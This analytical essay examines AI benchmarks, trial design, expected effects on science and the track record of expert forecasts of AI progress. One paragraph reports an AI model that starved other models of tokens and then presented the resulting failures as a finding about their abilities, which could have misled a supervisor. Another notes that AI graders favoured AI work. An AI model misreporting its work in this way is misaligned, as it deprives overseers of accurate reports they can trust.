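Part of the gap between GDPval and the Remote Labor Index comes from the choice of tasks. Many of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index involve 3D models, animation or sound, and most of these require an AI system to see well. Kelly and colleagues found that visual mistakes caused 73 per cent of the wrong answers in their exam. Poor vision would therefore limit AI much more in mechanical engineering than in law. In 8 per cent of wrong answers, the model missed a changed detail and answered a familiar version of the question. Lawyers have more reason to worry about this rarer mistake, because a model might misread a standard contract with one altered clause in the same way.

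How long a task takes people is a poor guide to how hard it is for AI. On the Remote Labor Index, models do no worse on projects that took people longer. They can produce some digital art in minutes when a person would need hours, but they can't do some quick jobs, such as transcribing music. So a model that can do a week's worth of one kind of work may still fail at an hour of another.

Results also depend heavily on the grader. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and calibrated it on older models, but the judge passed 17.9 per cent of GPT-5.5's projects, while human graders passed 6.3 per cent. To catch the fake picture of the bathroom, a judge has to open the 3D file and look around, which AI systems still do badly. Hong also found that models preferred their own work to better work by people. A test that relies on AI graders could therefore overstate how close AI is to professionals,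 even if it ranks the models correctly.

How much context the model is given also matters. GDPval supplies the files that each task needs, while Epoch AI expects models to find out more for themselves and to notice when something is wrong. In one task described in *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other AI models and allowed them so few tokens that 22 per cent of the runs gave no answer. It then presented these failures as a finding about the models' abilities, which a supervisor who saw only the finished report might have believed.

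The largest difference is between doing well on average and getting everything right. Suppose a task has 20 requirements and a system has an independent 82 per cent chance of meeting each one. It would meet all 20 only 2 per cent of the time, and would need a 96.6 per cent chance on each to meet them all half the time. This is why Fable 5.2 could satisfy most of Epoch AI's requirements and still produce nothing that Epoch AI would accept from an employee without changes. For the same reason, a fairly small further improvement could make its work acceptable on many tasks at once. Epoch AI has already dropped basic chart-making from the test, because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on its first try.

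### What a convincing demonstration would need

A good trial for law might use patent licences, and one for engineering might use the design of laboratory instruments. Either would need:

- recent jobs drawn at random from real firms, which the AI system can't have seen in training
- random assignment of each job to AI alone, a professional alone or a professional with AI
- the same information and the same total budget for each group, including the cost of checking the work
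- graders from the profession who don't know who did the work, and who look up the citations or redo the calculations
- repeated jobs with small changes, for the people as well as the AI
- a separate count of serious errors
- a follow-up some years later, to see whether the licences survived disputes and the instruments kept working.

Showing that AI makes fewer serious errors takes a much larger trial than showing that graders prefer its work. If graders prefer the AI's work 60 per cent of the time, about 200 blind comparisons would usually be enough to show a preference. But if professionals make a serious error in 2 per cent of jobs and AI does so in 1 per cent, a trial would need about 2,300 jobs in each group to detect the difference reliably. None of the general tests is nearly that large, so they are far from enough to support a claim that AI is safer than a professional.

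Such a trial would show that AI produces better work at the same cost, but not that it could hold the job. To show that, someone would have to leave an AI system in charge of a practice for a year or more, with clients who change their minds and forget to mention things. In many cases, the law would also require a licensed person to stay responsible. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) thinks Fable 5.2 is almost as good as most experts at most intellectual work on a computer, but points out that using a computer is only one part of most jobs.

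### How much of this would speed up science

Legal work delays science mainly through contracts, patents and regulation. Suppose a three-year project loses three months to agreements about sharing data. If AI made those agreements instant, the project would finish 1.09 times as fast. The real gain would be smaller, because both sides have to agree, and two excellent AI lawyers could negotiate for as long as two human ones. AI could make patent delays worse. American examiners take about two years to decide on an application, and ten times as many well-written applications would lengthen the queue unless the patent office used AI too. An AI lawyer might find a quicker route through existing drug regulations, but only governments can change them.

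Better engineers could help much more, because they can speed up experiments. Around 2012, new electron detectors made cryo-electron microscopes, which image frozen molecules, sharp enough to show many proteins in near-atomic detail. Over the next decade, the number of structures biologists published with this method rose from fewer than a hundred a year to several thousand a year. AI that regularly designed instruments this useful would relieve one of the bottlenecks that more reasoning does not.

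Factories are a harder case, because people still have to build them. If a drug factory takes one year to design and three to build and approve, instant design would cut the total from four years to three, which is only 1.33 times as fast. An AI engineer would also have to shorten construction, perhaps by designing parts that workers could assemble elsewhere and bolt together on site. None of the general tests measures this kind of engineering, although it would matter more to the pace of science than most of the work they measure.

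## What forecasters expect, and how their forecasts have fared

Few surveys have asked directly about the pace of science, but experts have forecast how capable AI will become, how much it will add to economic growth and when it will help to solve a famous mathematical problem. Enough time has passed to check some of these forecasts against what happened.

### The expert panel

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make and judge predictions, has run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) since June 2025. Its 339 experts are computer scientists, economists, people working in the AI industry and policy researchers (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). The panel also includes about 60 superforecasters, who were unusually accurate in earlier forecasting tournaments, and a large sample of the public.

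Fewer than one in ten of the people on the institute's recruitment lists joined the panel. The institute weights the answers so that the panel resembles the original lists, and finds that this doesn't change the main results. But if people who think AI is important were keener to join, and their jobs and citations are similar to everyone else's, the weighted panel would still overrepresent their views.

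Panellists receive a survey each month, with background figures and written rules for deciding each outcome. The median expert spends 44 minutes on it. The institute ties part of their pay to accuracy, using scoring rules under which people do best by reporting what they believe. The Brier score is the standard example. If someone gives an event probability *p*, the penalty is (1 − *p*)² if it happens and *p*² if it doesn't, so a confident mistake brings a far larger penalty than a cautious one.

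Experts disagree a great deal, but their professions explain very little of the disagreement. Economists and AI company staff gave similar forecasts on most questions. About half of the variation in the forecasts comes from differences between experts, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty.

### What the 23 per cent means

The panel's "rapid" scenario for 2030 comes closest to the claim about a century of progress. In it, AI systems working on their own do years of research in months, weeks or days, and no freelance software engineer can outperform AI. In the "moderate" scenario, automated laboratories with human assistants make rapid advances, but their inventions are incremental rather than revolutionary. In the "slow" scenario, AI helps with routine research and people still make nearly all the breakthroughs. All three scenarios describe what AI could do cheaply and reliably,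 whether or not anyone uses it that way.

The average expert expected 23 per cent of panellists to choose "rapid" as the best match at the end of 2030, and 28 per cent to choose "slow". The institute first reported these figures as the probability of each scenario. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, a 2025 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objected that a predicted share of votes is not a probability. A forecast that Joe Biden will win 55 per cent of the vote doesn't mean he has a 55 per cent chance of winning.

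The share of a panel expected to call AI progress "rapid" can be very different from the probability that a majority will. Suppose one expert is sure that AI in 2030 will be a borderline case, which 23 per cent of the panel will call rapid. Another sees a 23 per cent chance of progress so dramatic that everyone calls it rapid, and otherwise expects nobody to. Both expect an average of 23 per cent of the votes, but the first sees no chance of a majority for "rapid", while the second sees a 23 per cent chance.

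One of the survey's authors, replying in a personal capacity, defended the use of probabilities but agreed that the report should have said "best matching". In December 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute rewrote the result as a share of panellists. It made the same change to its announcement, according to a comment on *Introducing LEAP*.

The post also argued that the slow scenario assumes too much progress. In that scenario, AI can do half of all freelance programming jobs that take a person eight hours, and robots can load a dishwasher in some homes. Someone who expected AI to stagnate had no suitable option, and starting the options so high may have pulled other answers upwards. The survey's author replied that "best matching" also covers slower outcomes, and that some panellists thought the slow scenario had already happened. Other questions put to the panel cover a wider range.

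A further difficulty is that a panellist in 2030 may have to choose one scenario to describe a world where mathematics has moved very fast and robotics has not. In the slow scenario, AI rarely finds new solutions to difficult problems. That is already plainly wrong for mathematics in 2026, but the scenario also describes household robots, which have to be judged separately.

### The update of June 2026

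The panel has come to expect a somewhat larger impact from AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares the panel's answers to the first survey with those given nine months later, in April and May 2026. Panellists rated the impact AI will have had by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

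The same survey covered artificial general intelligence, under a demanding definition. AI would have to outperform nine out of ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 per cent of their non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that such AI existed. Assuming they did agree by then, the median forecast for when was 2050. Together, these answers imply only about a 40 per cent chance of such agreement by 2050.

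In June 2026, Amodei thought powerful AI was likely within about two years if present trends continued. His definition differs from the panel's, but not by enough to explain a two-decade gap between their forecasts. If the panel is right, the 5 to 10 years of accelerated progress in biology that Amodei describes probably won't begin until the 2040s or later.

At least one of the panel's short-run forecasts already looks too low. When the survey opened on 20 April, METR's tests showed AI completing, with 80 per cent reliability, software tasks that take a human expert 1.5 hours. The median expert expected that figure to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Most of the progress the experts expected in eight months had appeared in less than three weeks. Several stronger models have come out since.

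### Why economists expect modest growth

In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, 2026), Karger, Kuusela and colleagues put the same three scenarios to economists, AI company employees, policy researchers, superforecasters and the public. Respondents did give probabilities in this survey, and the average economist gave 61.4 per cent to moderate or rapid progress by 2030.

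Yet the median respondent in every group expected the American economy to grow by only 2.5 per cent a year. The usual official and private forecasts are lower, at about 2.0 per cent for the medium run and 1.7 per cent for the long run. In the rapid scenario, experts expected growth of around 4 per cent and economists expected 3.5 per cent. The United States grew at such rates after the Second World War.

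A century of progress in a decade would normally mean much more growth than this if people put the new technology to use as it arrived. Fitting a century of productivity growth at the 2019 to 2025 pace into a decade would take growth of 10.5 per cent a year. If economic growth rose from 2 to 4 per cent and better technology accounted for all of the increase, productivity would grow at about 3 per cent a year instead of 1. The technology in use would then improve three times as fast, rather than ten times.

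One explanation is delay. The respondents pointed to slow adoption, an ageing population, infrastructure shortages and how long earlier general-purpose technologies took to affect the economy. A respondent could also believe AI will be able to do years of research in days, but expect laws or habits to prevent it from doing so.

Delay explains the study's 2030 forecasts better than its 2050 forecasts. If AI could drastically shorten research timelines by 2030, the results would have 20 years to reach factories and hospitals by 2050. Electric motors took about twice that long to spread, but not every technology spreads so slowly.

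The other explanation is that economists don't believe capable AI would speed up science, or the economy, anywhere near tenfold. Karger and colleagues found that experts disagree about long-run growth mainly because they disagree about how highly capable AI would affect the economy, and less because they disagree about how quickly it will arrive. Published models also differ widely. One estimate the study cites has AI adding 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth, while a model of the economy after artificial general intelligence allows productivity to grow by more than 18 per cent.

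A forecast of 4 per cent growth is therefore compatible both with a century's worth of discoveries that people are slow to use and with no such acceleration in science. A survey could distinguish these by asking the same economists about discoveries, for example how many diseases would have a new treatment that succeeded in trials by 2040 under the rapid scenario. A high number would mean that they expect a delay in using discoveries rather than doubt the acceleration.

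### A Millennium Problem ahead of schedule

In August and September 2025, LEAP asked whether AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Problem. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports that the median expert gave a 10 per cent chance by the end of 2027, 20 per cent by 2030 and 60 per cent by 2040. AI produced a solution to one of these problems in September 2026.

The forecast correctly rated a solution by 2040 as more likely than not, at 60 per cent, but the solution came 14 years before that deadline. If the forecast chance rose steadily between 2030 and 2040, the median expert expected it to reach 50 per cent by mid-2038, about 12 years after the problem was solved.

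Optimists on the panel often cited Demis Hassabis, who had said in January 2025 that Google DeepMind was close to solving one of the problems, perhaps within a year and a half. He was nearly right about the date, but a different company solved one first. Pessimists pointed to mathematicians' slow progress on the problems and argued that solving another would take deep new concepts. One cited the Clay Mathematics Institute's president, who had said in June 2025 that AI was very far from making any serious contribution to work on them.

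Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who also works on the panel, was more confident than most about 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* gives his figures. The table scores his forecasts and the median expert's as if the problem had been solved.

| Deadline | Median expert | Brier penalty | Mayland | Brier penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
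| End of 2027 | 10% | 0.81 | 2% | 0.96 |
| End of 2030 | 20% | 0.64 | 40% | 0.36 |
| End of 2040 | 60% | 0.16 | 80% | 0.04 |

Mayland had read the terms of the question, which counts a solution only when the Clay Mathematics Institute reports one. The institute's *Rules for the Millennium Prize Problems* require a solution to appear in a qualifying outlet and then wait at least two years before the institute will consider it. A proof from September 2026 can't meet that condition before September 2028, so the 2027 question will resolve as "no". Mayland's forecast of 2 per cent looks bad now, but its penalty will be 0.0004, compared with 0.01 for the median expert's forecast.

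The later questions also remain formally open. OpenAI doesn't intend to claim the prize, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof*. That may not matter, because the Clay institute doesn't accept direct submissions, but it gives OpenAI less reason to publish in a suitable journal. Alpöge hasn't written a paper on the Riemann hypothesis. A majority of five mathematicians would also have to judge that AI's part was original, important and probably indispensable, which they should find easy.

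The 2030 forecast is the fairest one to judge, because the small print affected it less. The median expert gave a 20 per cent chance to something that has now happened in substance. Events with a 20 per cent chance happen one time in five, so a single surprise doesn't show that the panel is biased, but it is some evidence of bias. If a panel consistently expects progress to be too slow, the events it gives a 20 per cent chance might happen 60 per cent of the time. This result is three times as likely from such a panel as from a well-calibrated one, so a reader who began by thinking the two equally likely should now be 75 per cent confident that this panel's forecasts are too slow.

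That applies to mathematics, and perhaps to other work that computers can check. It is much weaker evidence about medicine, and it doesn't help decide between the forecasts for AI-discovered drugs in 2040. The median expert expected these drugs to make up 5 per cent of the sales of newly approved American drugs in 2030 and 25 per cent in 2040. Superforecasters, usually the more cautious group, expected 45 per cent in 2040.

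### Faster on tests, slower in the world

The Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament in 2022 in which 169 superforecasters and subject experts answered questions about threats to humanity and related technologies. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 questions, out of 172, that have resolved.

| Outcome | Experts' forecast | Superforecasters' forecast |
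|---|---|---|
| AI reaches gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% chance | 2.3% chance |
| AI's score on MATH, a mathematics benchmark | 21.4% chance | 9.3% chance |
| Hydrogen made with renewable power costs $7.50 per kg in 2024 | $3.50 | $4.50 |
| Machines capture 0.01 million tonnes of CO₂ from the air in 2024 | 0.60 million | 0.32 million |

Forecasters underestimated AI's performance on tests and overestimated progress in two technologies that need large physical plants. For carbon capture, their median forecasts were 32 and 60 times too high. One would expect this pattern if thinking gets faster but construction doesn't. However, it comes from a handful of questions, and the AI results are closely related, because the same improvements in language models raised all the scores. Subsidies and energy prices may explain the climate results better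 than any general rule about physical technology.

Well-known individuals have tended to err in the other direction. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a small website that tracks prominent predictions, had settled five by September. Only one, that AI would win an Olympiad gold medal, was correct. The failures included Amodei's prediction that AI would write 90 per cent of code by 2025. The site picks the most attention-grabbing claims, so its failure rate is weak evidence about more careful ones.

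Forecasts about driverless taxis will soon provide another test outside software. Driverless taxis supplied about 0.27 per cent of American ride-hailing trips in late 2024, and the median expert expected 7.3 per cent in 2027, which would require the share to triple every year. Mayland expected it to double each year and reach 2.2 per cent, because companies have to deal with regulators city by city.

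In the 2022 tournament, people's accuracy on short-run questions had almost no correlation with their views on long-term risks, so it gives little help in deciding whose views of the next few decades to trust. Better short-run forecasters may not solve this problem. AI models have probably matched superforecasters on one standard test, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, but that test doesn't show who is right about 2040.

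Individual forecasters in the tournament also failed to beat a simple rule that continues the current trend. The median of all their forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's, but it didn't beat the rule either. The rule is hard to apply to a century of progress in a decade because the result depends on which trend is continued. Continuing American productivity growth of 1 per cent a year gives ten years of progress in the next decade, while MacAskill and Moorhouse's equation gives well over a hundred if AI matches human researchers and its research effort keeps growing at anything like the present rate.
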